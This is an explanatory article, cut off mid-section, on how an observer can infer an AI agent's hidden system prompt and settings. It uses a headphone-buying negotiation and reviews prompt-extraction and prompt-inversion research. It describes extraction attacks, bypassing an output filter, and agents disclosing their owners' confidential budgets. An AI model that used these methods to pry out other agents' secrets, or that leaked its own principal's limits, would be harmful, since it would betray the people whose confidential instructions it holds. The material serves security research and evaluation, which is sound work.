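# Inferring an AI counterparty's hidden instructions and configuration during an interaction

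## What an agent's hidden instructions are and what the other side can see

An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads incoming messages, chooses the next step and acts on behalf of a person or company. Such agents already shop and haggle, and the other party, or counterparty, may also be an agent. Each agent works from instructions that its owner supplied and its counterparty cannot see. Inferring those instructions means working out what they are, or at least what they imply, during the interaction.

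A consumer who wants wireless headphones might hand the purchase to an agent that runs on a well-known, publicly available model. The consumer instructs the agent to pay at most $200 and to keep that limit confidential. A shop's agent answers its questions and quotes prices. Economists call the $200 limit the buyer's reservation price, meaning the worst price at which a party will still make a deal. The shop would profit from knowing it, because it could then ask for just under that amount. The shop's agent can see which model the buyer's agent runs on, but not the limit.

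Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, ran this purchase as an experiment, with Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 as both buyer and seller. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) includes a similar buyer's prompt. It gives the agent a dollar budget that it must not exceed, and instructs it to reject any higher price and say that it cannot afford it. Whenever an agent follows that last instruction, the seller can conclude that its budget is below the price just quoted.

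Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used the same arrangement to trade real goods. The company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they would buy and sell, at what prices and in what style, and each person's agent received a separate prompt based on the answers. In the run whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bid $3 for nineteen ping-pong balls and mentioned in the same message that its owner had allowed it one purchase under $5.

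### How a deployed agent is put together

The underlying model is the language model before anyone adds instructions. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats. The agent's configuration is everything the deployer adds or sets: the system prompt, goals and limits, tools, memory, sampling settings and any fine-tuning. The system prompt is text placed before the conversation, and the other side usually can't see it.

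*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the prompt is assembled for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program on the user's machine sends OpenAI's server a block of instructions, a list of tools the model may call, and a list of input items. The input begins with a message about file permissions and network access, followed by any custom instructions, a note of the working directory, and then the user's typed message. Each item has a role. In descending order of priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The server arranges all of this into one prompt. If the model requests a tool call, Codex runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary message.

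Because of this loop, one visible reply may depend on many tool results that the other party never sees. For example, the buyer's agent could have looked up a rival shop's price between two messages. The conversation history behind a reply can also differ from the other party's transcript. Codex normally includes the whole conversation in the prompt, but it substitutes a shorter summary when the text grows too long.

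Two parts of the configuration, sampling settings and fine-tuning, contain no instructions. Sampling settings, especially temperature, control how often the software picks a less probable token. Fine-tuning is additional training that changes the model's learned parameters, so a fine-tuned agent's model differs somewhat from the public model of the same name.

Even the deployer may not see all of an agent's instructions. In August 2025, Simon Willison, a software developer who collects system prompts on his blog, found that GPT-5 could give the day's date when called through OpenAI's developer interface, whether or not he supplied a system prompt. OpenAI seems to have been inserting text of its own. Published prompts can also be incomplete. When xAI explained a run of antisemitic output from its model Grok in July 2025, it blamed prompt lines that, as Willison noted, were missing from the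 prompts it had published.

### What one line can do

In April 2026, OpenAI released the code for its command-line Codex together with the base instructions for GPT-5.5. In those instructions, OpenAI told the model to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless the user's query plainly called for them. According to the Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*, the prohibition appears twice in a text of more than 3,500 words.

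OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why Codex was given an instruction to keep creature words out of its output. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the pattern to training for "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. The reward signal for that personality had favoured outputs with creature words, and the pattern spread to conversations where Nerdy was off. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added the instruction to Codex. It also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the creatures back. The post doesn't report how often goblins appear with and without the instruction, so the size of the effect is unknown.

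OpenAI did publish figures for the Nerdy personality, which had its own system prompt. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy on as with it off. This makes the word evidence of which personality is on. A random mention of "goblin" has a two-in-three chance of coming from Nerdy, compared with one in forty for a random response. Some of that gap may be due to who chose Nerdy and what they asked about, because the figures came from ordinary traffic and OpenAI had not assigned the personality at random.

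The Codex line is harder to detect because it suppresses a behavior. A coding session without goblins looks unremarkable to an observer who has never used GPT-5.5, but one who knows how often the model mentions goblins without that line can count their absence as evidence of the instruction.

### Behaviour as a conditional probability

All of this fits into one expression:

P(action | model, configuration, history)

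This is the probability that the agent takes a particular action (a message, an offer, a tool call) given its underlying model, its configuration and everything that has happened so far. It is a probability because sampling can make the same agent respond differently to the same message on different runs. The probability of the agent's whole side of a conversation is the product of the probabilities of its successive actions, each conditional on the history before it.

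An observer who knows which model the agent runs on still has to work out its configuration. The two sides share most of the interaction history, apart from tool results and other private context, so the observer can ask which configurations would have made the agent's actions likely. The effect of a prompt line also depends on the model. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes on the Grok episode, objected that no small change to the system prompt could make other companies' models produce such output.

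Alavi and Nozari write a version of the same formula, B(T | I), for the probability of a transcript T given an instruction I, with the model held constant. They set six price levels from $50 to $500 and ran sixty conversations at each. Another instance of Haiku then read every transcript and estimated the most the buyer would pay. A description of the consumer influenced how the agent talked much more than a secret dollar limit did. When the prompt contained a limit and a confidentiality order, as in the headphone example, the estimates rose by only 21 cents for each extra dollar of true budget and missed by $92 on average. When the prompt gave no figure and only described the consumer (a graduate student for whom every dollar matters, or an audiophile with thousands of dollars of equipment), the estimates rose dollar for dollar and missed by $48.

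The weak result for the number is hard to generalize, because the seller's agent in this experiment could offer at most a 10% discount and was told not to bring up budget. A seller that haggled might learn more.

An observer may not know which model an agent runs on, but the list of candidates is short. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, though each family has several versions. Nine of the 30 let the customer choose among providers. The developers of 23 keep the whole product closed, and for 21 the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI.

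Two bargaining experiments gave different results on how much the configuration matters once the model is known. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write prompts for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota Camry. Everyone had the same goal and the same bonus scheme, but the outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained directly. Who wrote the prompt mattered as much as shared information or code, and often more. In Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. The model did significantly affect prices. For the same item, agents on the larger Claude Opus 4.5 sold for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less than agents on Haiku.

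The two studies tested different kinds of instruction. Imas and colleagues' participants wrote a strategic playbook and could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting it, whereas volunteers in Anthropic's Project Deal were interviewed for under ten minutes. Aggressive sellers in Project Deal got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. This gives a seller's agent facing our headphone buyer some reason to care more about the buyer's limit than about its tone.

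### Text, meaning and the next move

An observer might want the exact text of the system prompt, or only its meaning, which for the headphone buyer is a ceiling of $200. The observer might also want to predict the agent's next move, such as whether it will accept $185. Success at one of these does not imply success at another.

An outsider can reproduce an agent's behaviour without recovering the text or meaning of its instructions. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) showed that many ordinary prompts have counterparts that look like gibberish to people but elicit similar behaviour from a language model. Someone who found such a string for the buyer's agent could simulate the agent but not read its limit from the string. *AgentXRay* (2026) rebuilds an agent system from outside and scores the reconstruction on how closely its outputs match the original's for the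 same inputs, regardless of what happens inside the original.

An agent can also reveal the meaning of its instructions without repeating their wording. In Alavi and Nozari's experiment, the consumer descriptions still revealed willingness to pay after another instance of Haiku had removed every reference to the buyer's job, possessions, way of life and finances from the transcripts. The estimates still rose by 93 cents per dollar of willingness to pay. The edited transcripts still contained shopping behavior, such as long deliberation over a $40 difference or questions about driver impedance.

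However, knowing what the instructions mean may not be enough to predict the agent's next action. *Read and Ignore* (2026) tested agents on several wordings of a prompt that all had the same meaning. In an education scenario, a Qwen model stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original wording, 0% under one paraphrase and 100% under another. The test used only ten runs per wording. Each model stayed within its broad class of outcome throughout, so the meaning did constrain the general course of a run, but it did not determine the specific actions within it.

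An agent's instructions sometimes have little effect on the result. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) covers 1,049 games among fifteen agents in which one agent asked another for something it held. Differences between holders accounted for roughly half of the variation in what they gave up, while differences between requesters accounted for only around 2%. Rewriting the requester's appeal changed its text but left the outcomes equivalent. The two versions of the requester's prompt differed only in one framing clause and in whether they listed reciprocity as permitted. Knowing which version the requester had would hardly have helped an observer forecast the outcome, though a larger change to the prompt might have had more effect.

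### What the observer has to work with

A counterparty sees at least an agent's messages and moves. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google launched in 2025 so that agents from different companies could delegate work to one another, formalises this minimum. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that an agent publishes a card with its name, skills, address and login method. The other side then gets messages, finished results and the state of the task, such as "working" or "completed", but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. An early version of Google's specification includes the principle that agents collaborate "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations".

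An agent's early moves can be weak evidence of its hidden instructions. In one game printed in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller listed an item at $34.99. A buyer with a hidden budget of $38.37 opened at $10.45. Another buyer, whose budget of $25.83 was below the list price, also opened low. The seller could hardly tell from the first round which buyer could pay the list price.

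Some observers can also see next-token probabilities, which certain interfaces return and which reveal how close the model came to writing something else. A counterparty in a negotiation would not normally receive them, because they go to whoever operates the agent. A private copy of the underlying model is easier to get. Anyone can download a model whose developer has released its parameters, and can usually pay for access to a closed one. The observer can give the copy a candidate instruction, such as a limit of $150, and compare its behaviour with the counterparty's. A downloaded model provides exact probabilities, but a commercial interface may return only samples, possibly shaped by hidden text like the text Willison found, and the provider can change the model without notice.

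Published work infers the configuration from this material in four ways. Prompt extraction gets the agent to state its hidden instructions. Prompt inversion reconstructs a hidden prompt from outputs that don't state it. Likelihood scoring takes a list of candidate instructions and measures how probable each one makes the agent's text. Inference from moves revises beliefs as offers and refusals come in. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) sets this task for a buyer's agent, which has to infer the private facts behind its counterpart's bargaining from price movements and language.

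## Getting an agent to state its instructions, and checking the result

A seller who wants to know the headphone buyer's limit could ask the buyer's agent for its instructions. This is called prompt extraction, and researchers have used it to obtain text from dozens of models since 2023. Confirming that the text is the real prompt is harder, because a language model can write equally fluent instructions that nobody gave it.

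### Why a model can repeat its prompt

The system prompt reaches the model as text, in the same input as the other party's message. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, write this as

f_p(q) = LM(p, q)

Here p is the hidden prompt, q is the other party's message and LM is the language model. The service, f_p, never displays p, but the model computes every reply from p and q together. An instruction to pay at most $200 can only affect a reply if the model uses those words when choosing tokens. Language models are also good at copying words from earlier in their input.

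A model is able to print its system prompt, but its training can make it refuse. Developers train models to give system text priority over user text, and some train them to decline when a user asks to see it. But developers also train models to do what users ask, so a model may reveal its instructions in one conversation and withhold them in another. Deployers can add software that blocks any reply containing the prompt, although Zhang and colleagues got past a simple filter of this kind on larger models.

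Some models receive special markers that separate the system prompt from the user's message. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both do, but Zhang and colleagues still recovered about 87% of the prompts they had hidden in each.

### Eleven models and a way to spot inventions

Those figures come from an experiment in which the researchers knew every hidden prompt. Zhang and colleagues took eleven models from four families (OpenAI's GPT models and the open models Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama-2-chat) and gave them prompts from three collections: 500 task instructions written by a language model, 200 opening messages shared by ChatGPT users, and 153 role descriptions that resemble real system prompts. For each prompt, they sent a fixed list of 105 requests, or 15 for GPT-4, each in a fresh conversation. They used only the text of the replies.

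The study used two measures of success. The strict measure required every sentence of the prompt to appear word for word in the guess. The looser one required at least 90% of the prompt's tokens to appear in the right order. Averaged over the three collections, success ranged from 67.9% (Alpaca-7B) to 95.2% (the largest Llama-2-chat) on the looser measure, and from 42.5% to 74.1% on the strict one. The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of model. For one version of Vicuna, the same guesses scored 42.5% on the strict measure and 94.2% on the looser one.

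Much of that gap comes from trivial differences such as capitalization. But an extraction of a fifty-token prompt passes the looser test with five tokens missing, and a price limit takes up fewer than five, so the missing tenth could be the part a negotiator needs.

An outsider can't check an extracted prompt against the real one, so Zhang and colleagues also looked for a way to recognise a true extraction. They reasoned that a model repeating real text should return the same text to different requests, while invented text should vary. They trained a small classifier on 16,000 extractions whose true prompts they knew. It compares each extraction with the others from the same prompt and estimates how much of the true prompt that extraction contains. Extractions that scored above 90% were right more than 90% of the time for every model plotted except Alpaca-7B, where the figure was about 80%.

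A later version of the paper covers deployed products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which revealed its prompt despite an instruction not to discuss it. The researchers could check their Claude 3 results against the system prompt Anthropic had published, which was dated 4 March 2024. The prompt they extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet on 13 March was mostly the same, but it lacked three sentences, on contested views, stereotyping and controversial topics, and had an extra one about links that Claude cannot open. Every repeat showed the same differences, so the researchers suggested that Anthropic had edited the prompt between the two dates. They may be right, but this can't be confirmed from Anthropic's public archive, which, according to Willison, begins in July 2024.

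### Forty-one models in January 2026

In the largest recent test, *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent to try to get other models to state their instructions. Their system, JustAsk, gave the agent a fixed set of approaches and 20 attempts per model, and let it shift towards the approaches that worked on that model. In January 2026 they ran it on 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Twelve were closed, 23 had downloadable parameters and six were community fine-tunes.

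They report success on all 41, with a single request being enough for 33. Closed models took 4.8 turns on average, and the fine-tunes took 1.3.

"Success" here means that the texts extracted from a model agreed with one another. An embedding model turned each text into a list of 3,072 numbers, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Zheng and colleagues compared texts from repeats of one approach, then texts from different approaches, and averaged the two results. They counted an extraction as successful if the average reached 0.7.

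The headline success rate depends heavily on that cut-off. It is 90.2% at 0.75, 73.2% at 0.80, and 46.3% at 0.85. Zheng and colleagues also graded the extracted texts by quality. Only 2% were verbatim, all from xAI's Grok. Another 29% gave detailed structure with specific rules, and the remaining 68% gave a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful and avoiding harm.

### What agreement is worth

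The true prompt does not enter the agreement score at any point. To see how much the score can tell an observer, it helps to write down a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another:

P(extractions agree | the text is the real prompt) / P(extractions agree | the text is invented)

Agreement is strong evidence if the model's inventions differ from one request to the next, because the denominator is then small, but it is almost no evidence if the model invents the same thing every time, because the ratio is then close to 1. Zhang and colleagues could measure how strong the evidence was in their setting because they had written the secrets into the models' inputs themselves.

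For most of the 41 models, nobody outside the companies knows the secret, and a model could invent consistent answers because post-trained models have learned to describe themselves with or without a system prompt. In Zheng and colleagues' worked example, one text has an assistant from "Company Y" list its principles as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty and mention that it declines harmful requests. The other text says much the same in different words. The pair scores 0.891, which the paper treats as a successful extraction, but nearly any commercial assistant could produce both texts with an empty system prompt.

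Some of the results counted as successes are visibly wrong. Eleven of the 41 models named a developer other than their own, and six of those never named the right one. Step3, from the Chinese company StepFun, identified itself as DeepSeek's model under three approaches, OpenAI's under a fourth and StepFun's under only one. It still passed, with an agreement score of 0.770. Zheng and colleagues attribute such errors to training on other companies' outputs. That seems right, and it means the text came from training, not from a prompt.

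Some of the models may have had no system prompt to extract. OpenRouter reaches models through their developer interfaces, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, notes that the system prompts Anthropic publishes for Claude do not apply to its developer interface. On the first attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 shared an identity and principles but, in the paper's summary, "denied verbatim document", possibly because there was none. Later attempts on Claude yielded text that agreed well enough to count, with a score of 0.874.

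Grok is the exception. According to the institute, xAI inserts text ahead of what developers send to Grok, and has published that text. So the one model that returned verbatim text is also known to have had text to return. Willison found that OpenAI does something similar with GPT-5, but the result for GPT-5.2-codex looks quite different from Grok's. It took eleven turns and produced what the paper describes as a "fictional template".

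A comparison run with an empty system prompt would show how much of the agreement comes from training, but Zheng and colleagues do not report one. In a controlled test, they installed their own prompts in four leading models and scored the extractions against them. The average similarity was 0.719 when the prompt had no protection. However, they built those prompts from the identities and guidelines they had extracted from the models earlier, so a model that ignored the installed prompt and described itself in its usual way would still have scored well.

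They also found that agreement and similarity to the true prompt rise together over a conversation, with a correlation of 0.94. That is helpful, but it doesn't show how much accuracy to expect at a given level of agreement, and it comes from prompts the team had supplied. They acknowledge in their limitations that, for models without a public prompt, the score measures agreement "rather than accuracy".

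### Comparisons with known text

The better evidence in *Just Ask* comes from a few agents whose real instructions are available. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passes parts of its work to subagents with their own prompts. When asked directly, it stated its instructions and then obtained those of the subagents. The programmers' group Piebald AI had recovered the same prompts from the software package that users install. For one subagent, which explores code without changing it, the two versions had a similarity of 0.94 and contained the same prohibitions on creating, modifying or deleting files.

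This figure covers a single 439-token prompt and can be confused with the 0.94 correlation. According to the paper's introduction, Claude Code disclosed 6,973 tokens of its own instructions, but that number is the total for five agents, and the main agent accounts for 1,707 of those tokens.

Other comparisons scored lower. The prompt extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 against the one xAI had published. Two open-source coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, scored 0.872 and 0.671. The Codex extraction would have failed if Zheng and colleagues had applied their 0.7 cut-off to similarity with the real prompt.

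They also hid a known prompt of 1,168 tokens in four models and allowed three attempts at each. JustAsk scored between 0.727 and 0.812. An older fixed list of requests did much better on DeepSeek V3 (0.950) and Gemini Flash (0.941), almost the same on Claude Sonnet 4, and slightly worse on GPT-4o, the hardest of the four. On Claude Sonnet 4, an agent that made a plain request scored 0.80, and more attempts did not improve it. The full system reached 0.889 after ten attempts, so by this measure, plain asking achieved most of the full system's score on this prompt.

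These results suggest that when an agent really has a prompt, asking for it can recover text close to the original, sometimes very close. They don't support the claim that all 41 models revealed their prompts.

### Similar text with the important parts missing

Similarity to the real prompt is a better test than agreement, but it can still mislead. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, give the example of an instruction to open the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. A version with instructions to refuse all three steps scores between 59 and 97 out of 100 on four standard measures of textual overlap. A version that keeps the meaning but uses a different format scores lower on all four measures, including 2.5 on the strictest.

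An extraction that gave the headphone buyer's limit as $150 instead of $200 would score even higher than the reversed instruction, since only one number would differ, but it would be useless or even harmful to the seller.

Li and colleagues therefore added their own measure. A language model picks out the true prompt's structural keywords, such as the agent's role, the names of its tools and the limits on its behaviour. The score is the share of those keywords that the extraction contains. They also compared whole sentences by meaning, using a different embedding model from Zheng and colleagues', so the two papers' similarity scores are not on the same scale.

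Their November 2026 study tested GPT-4o, by then an old model, with 150 system prompts of rising complexity, from personas of about 100 tokens to real commercial prompts, some of 4,000 tokens or more. The commercial prompts came largely from public collections of leaks. The leaks didn't need to be accurate for this purpose, because the researchers put the text into the model themselves and knew exactly what it had received.

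Extraction got worse as prompts became longer and more structured. It also got worse when the researchers hid the model's reasoning and tool calls and showed only the final answer, which is all a counterparty normally sees. Their system, ExtraHerO, starts from a template of what agent prompts usually contain and revises it as answers come in. On the chatbot, it averaged 75 out of 100 for sentence similarity and recovered 31% of the keywords, with a standard deviation of 30 points, so it recovered some prompts almost completely and others hardly at all. A simple direct request averaged 50 for similarity and recovered 17% of the keywords.

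Li and colleagues then tried six agents that operate a phone, a browser or a computer by reading the screen. These produced the widest gaps between the two measures. ExtraHerO's results were:

| Agent | Platform | Sentence similarity (out of 100) | Keywords recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | Phone | 82.5 | 76.9% |
| AppAgent | Phone | 82.5 | 33.3% |
| BrowserUse | Web | 86.2 | 26.7% |
| SeeAct | Web | 78.0 | 4.0% |
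| Agent-S | PC | 86.8 | 34.6% |
| UFO | PC | 79.3 | 17.1% |

The two phone agents have the same similarity score, but the extraction from one contains more than twice the share of keywords. An older method scored 74 for similarity on MobileAgent without recovering any keywords. Texts that describe AI agents tend to resemble one another, so a method that starts from a template of such texts may gain some similarity before it has learned anything. The researchers attribute the low result for SeeAct to its very wordy tool descriptions, which a compact extraction can't cover.

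Li and colleagues also ran agents on the extracted prompts. With most extraction methods, the agents' replies resembled the original agent's in wording, but only the prompts extracted by ExtraHerO led agents to take a substantial share of the same actions.

Keyword recall counts how many of the real prompt's keywords appear in an extraction, but ignores anything the extraction adds. One of the chatbot prompts defines a stock-control bot for a retail warehouse. The bot checks a product's stock and, if fewer than ten units are left, forecasts demand and may reorder. ExtraHerO recovered every keyword and the ten-unit rule, but it also added duties that aren't in the real prompt, including attention to seasonality, supplier reliability and regulatory compliance. The ten-unit rule would be very useful to a supplier dealing with this bot, but the supplier couldn't tell from the extracted text that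 the rule is real and the concern for supplier reliability is made up.

### Which prompts are public

Checking an extracted prompt requires a published one to compare it with, and accounts differ on which companies publish theirs. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the prompts for its chat products. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute had listed two companies, Anthropic and xAI, and found no published prompts for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

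The institute's list fits the other evidence better, since Zheng and colleagues used xAI's published prompt for Grok as a reference in January 2026. Willison may have left xAI out because its published prompts had turned out to be incomplete in July 2025. He wrote at the time that xAI's manual process for updating its public collection was clearly not good enough. A prompt in that collection is therefore good but not conclusive evidence of what Grok was given.

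Anthropic's record is more regular. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, describes an official page for each model that keeps earlier versions, and has turned these pages into a public history that anyone can compare line by line. The series is current. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian edition of one of these pages, contains an English prompt dated 9 November 2026.

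Nearly the reverse is true of coding agents. OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral release the source code of theirs, including the prompts, while Anthropic publishes no prompts for Claude Code or for Cowork, its agent for office work. But Claude Code runs on the user's own machine, so a determined user can read its prompt in the installed software or in the traffic it sends, as Willison did in October 2025. A counterparty cannot do this when the agent runs on someone else's computer.

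Regulators may see more than the public does. The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models calls for companies that sign it to include the system prompt in a report on each model to the EU's AI Office.

### How complete a "full" prompt is

Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, a well-known collector of extracted prompts who goes by Pliny posted what he presented as its system prompt. According to the security vendor Penligent, Pliny put its length at more than 270,000 characters. That seems far longer than a chat assistant would need, but the length alone doesn't prove that the posted text contains inventions or that Anthropic left most of the prompt out of its official version.

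Neither has to be true, because the official version covers only part of what the model receives. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the German edition of the official page, describes its text as the core prompt for the Claude website and phone apps. Willison came across the rest by accident. He asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, which the official prompt no longer mentions, and received detailed rules for using it. He then asked where the rules came from. According to the model's reply, the core prompt is followed by blocks of text for whichever features are switched on, including memory, web search, citations and file creation.

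That answer is itself an extraction, and Willison had no official text to check it against. It does fit his May 2025 report that Anthropic's published prompts left out the descriptions of Claude's tools. It also fits the fact that the tool still had specific rules after the sentence about it disappeared from the core prompt. A posted text many times as long as the official one could therefore be an accurate copy from the same product, with instructions for the session's features included, so length alone can't show whether it is accurate.

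Tool definitions can add a lot of text to a prompt, and people who post prompts don't all copy them in full. *Claude System Prompt (claude.ai chat interface)* (2026), a user's copy dated 9 June, covers about twenty tools but, according to a note at the top, summarises their technical definitions. Another user could copy the same input in full and have a much longer document, and both might call theirs the full prompt.

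Part of the June copy can be checked against an official source. Its opening description of Claude Fable 5 matches word for word the text in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian edition of the official page. The copy also has a line about voice notes before the official text begins. The match suggests the core is accurate, but anyone could have pasted that part from Anthropic's site, so it is little evidence for the rest.

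Two posted prompts can also differ because they come from different models or products. Pliny compared the Fable 5.1 text with an earlier capture from Opus 5, which is another model. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) makes a closer comparison, between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, though it too takes the newer text from a public collection of leaks. The Claude website and Claude Code are separate products, so their prompts can differ even when the model is the same.

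The date of an extracted prompt also matters, because prompts change. Anthropic's official Opus 5 prompt of 24 July 2026 names Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 among the newest models, while the November version names Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 and adds a passage on voice mode. Readers can use such details to estimate when someone captured an undated text. Claude Code's prompt has changed far more. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports that Anthropic shortened it drastically for the Fable 5 generation, because those models did better with fewer instructions and examples. The instructions that Zheng and colleagues extracted in January are probably of mostly historical interest now.

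The hidden text may change even within a single conversation. The November prompt for Opus 5 lists six kinds of reminder that Anthropic may insert when some condition is met, such as a conversation growing long. An extraction made before a reminder arrives will not contain it. According to the same prompt, a user who chose one of the Fable models may have reached Opus 5 instead, because Anthropic redirects some queries on sensitive topics. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, but someone trying to extract Fable's prompt in one of them could get Opus 5's prompt and post it under the wrong name.

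### Checking a prompt that nobody has published

The consumer who sent an agent to buy headphones wrote a private prompt. The seller will never find an official copy, so it has to check any extracted prompt by other means.

Agreement between an agent's answers is one sign that it has stated its real instructions, and it is more convincing for specific text than for generic principles. When OpenAI introduced a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison asked for its instructions in several ways, got the same text each time, and concluded that he probably had the real prompt. The text contained unusual rules about teaching, written for a new feature, so the model was unlikely to have produced them repeatedly from its training. Similarly, a buyer's agent that gives the same odd figure, such as $187, in reply to several different questions provides better evidence of its instructions than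 one that repeatedly says it values honesty.

An observer can also check an extracted prompt by testing one of its details. In August 2025 another user extracted a hidden prompt from GPT-5 with a setting called "oververbosity", set to 3 out of 10. Willison searched for the phrase and found it in earlier leaks from ChatGPT. He then asked GPT-5 what its oververbosity setting was, without giving the number, and it answered about 3 out of 10. He still described the leaked text only as probably accurate. The matching number is modest support, since a low setting is a natural guess for a model that writes concisely. The appearance of such an unusual word in earlier leaks is stronger support.

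An agent that can search the web may also report a prompt it found online instead of its own. In July 2025 a user obtained what looked like the system prompt of Grok 4 Heavy. Willison pointed out that the agent might have found the prompt of ordinary Grok 4 on the web. Text obtained this way would be the wrong prompt, even though it would be consistent across attempts and exactly match a published document. A model could make the same mistake without searching if its training data included published or leaked prompts.

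The remaining check is to run the extracted text and compare the resulting behaviour with the agent's. Zhang and colleagues used this to identify the model behind a service, giving the extracted prompt to six candidate models and picking the one whose outputs most resembled the service's. Across 60 test services they chose correctly 71.7% of the time, against about 17% for guessing. A seller that already knows the model can try the extracted instructions on its own copy. If the copy behaves clearly differently from the buyer's agent, the text is probably wrong or incomplete. A close match would be weaker evidence about the wording, since Melamed, McCabe and colleagues showed that very different strings can elicit similar behaviour, but the seller may care more about the behaviour than the wording.

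## Reconstructing a prompt from the agent's outputs

With prompt inversion, the seller infers the instructions given to the headphone buyer's agent from messages the agent has already sent. The seller doesn't have to ask for the instructions, so ordering the agent to keep its prompt confidential doesn't directly block the method.

This is an inverse problem. In the forward direction, a language model takes a prompt x and assigns a probability P(y | x) to every possible output y. Inversion starts from y and looks for x. Bayes' rule connects the two directions:

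P(x | y) ∝ P(y | x) × P(x)

P(x) is the prior, the probability of each prompt before the observer sees any output. An observer with a copy of the underlying model can calculate P(y | x) for any prompt, but there are far too many prompts to try them all. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^47 different ten-token prompts, and many real system prompts are hundreds or thousands of tokens long.

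Some published methods train a second model to guess the prompt from the output, while others search for a prompt whose output matches. Both work much better with the model's next-token probabilities than with only its text.

### What the probabilities contain

Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Each time it writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in that vocabulary, but a reader sees only the chosen token. That token can carry at most 15 bits of information about the prompt, because 15 bits are enough to identify one of 32,000 items. The full list of probabilities can carry much more, since every number in it depends on the whole prompt.

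Suppose the buyer's agent receives a quote of $185. The probability that its reply begins with "Unfortunately" might be 11% if its prompt sets a limit of $200 and 14% if the limit is $190. The reply will probably begin with some other word in both cases, so someone who sees only the text would miss a difference that the probabilities would show.

In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested how long such traces last. They replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym, then compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change. Far from the replaced word, a standard measure that gives the most likely tokens the most weight could show almost no difference. But the full lists of probabilities, stored at 16-bit precision, still differed among tokens that the model would almost never choose.

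The researchers then trained an inverter, a second language model that turns one of these lists back into a prompt. They used T5, a model with 222 million parameters that reads one sequence and writes another. T5 expects a sequence of word vectors, so they cut the 32,000 log probabilities into 42 pieces, passed each piece through a small network, and gave T5 the results in place of word vectors. The training data came from a collection of 2.33 million prompts.

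The inverter exactly recovered 27% of prompts held out from training for the pretrained Llama-2 7B and 23% for the chat version. When Morris and colleagues trained an inverter on one sampled reply per prompt from the chat model instead of its probabilities, exact recovery fell to zero. That inverter still scored 65 out of 100 on token F1, compared with 76 for the one using probabilities. Token F1 combines the share of guessed tokens that belong to the prompt with the share of the prompt's tokens that appear in the guess, ignoring their order.

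The errors were often in the details a negotiator would want. One prompt asked whether Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year *Of Mice and Men* came out. The inverter returned a similar question about *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize, with the correct publication year for that book. A price limit is the same kind of detail, so an inverter might well recover that the buyer has one but get the figure wrong.

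An inverter also works less well on models other than the one it was trained for. When an inverter trained for the pretrained 7B version of Llama 2 was used on the 13B version, token F1 dropped from 78 to 55. Between the chat versions, it dropped from 76 to 44.

### Using several steps of output

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by using the probabilities from many steps of a reply instead of one. Each step adds a list of probabilities as long as the vocabulary, so the paper's method, PILS, uses linear algebra to compress the lists.

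The last layer of a language model holds a vector h of D numbers. The model multiplies h by a fixed matrix to get one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For token i, this gives

log p_i = w_i · h − log Z

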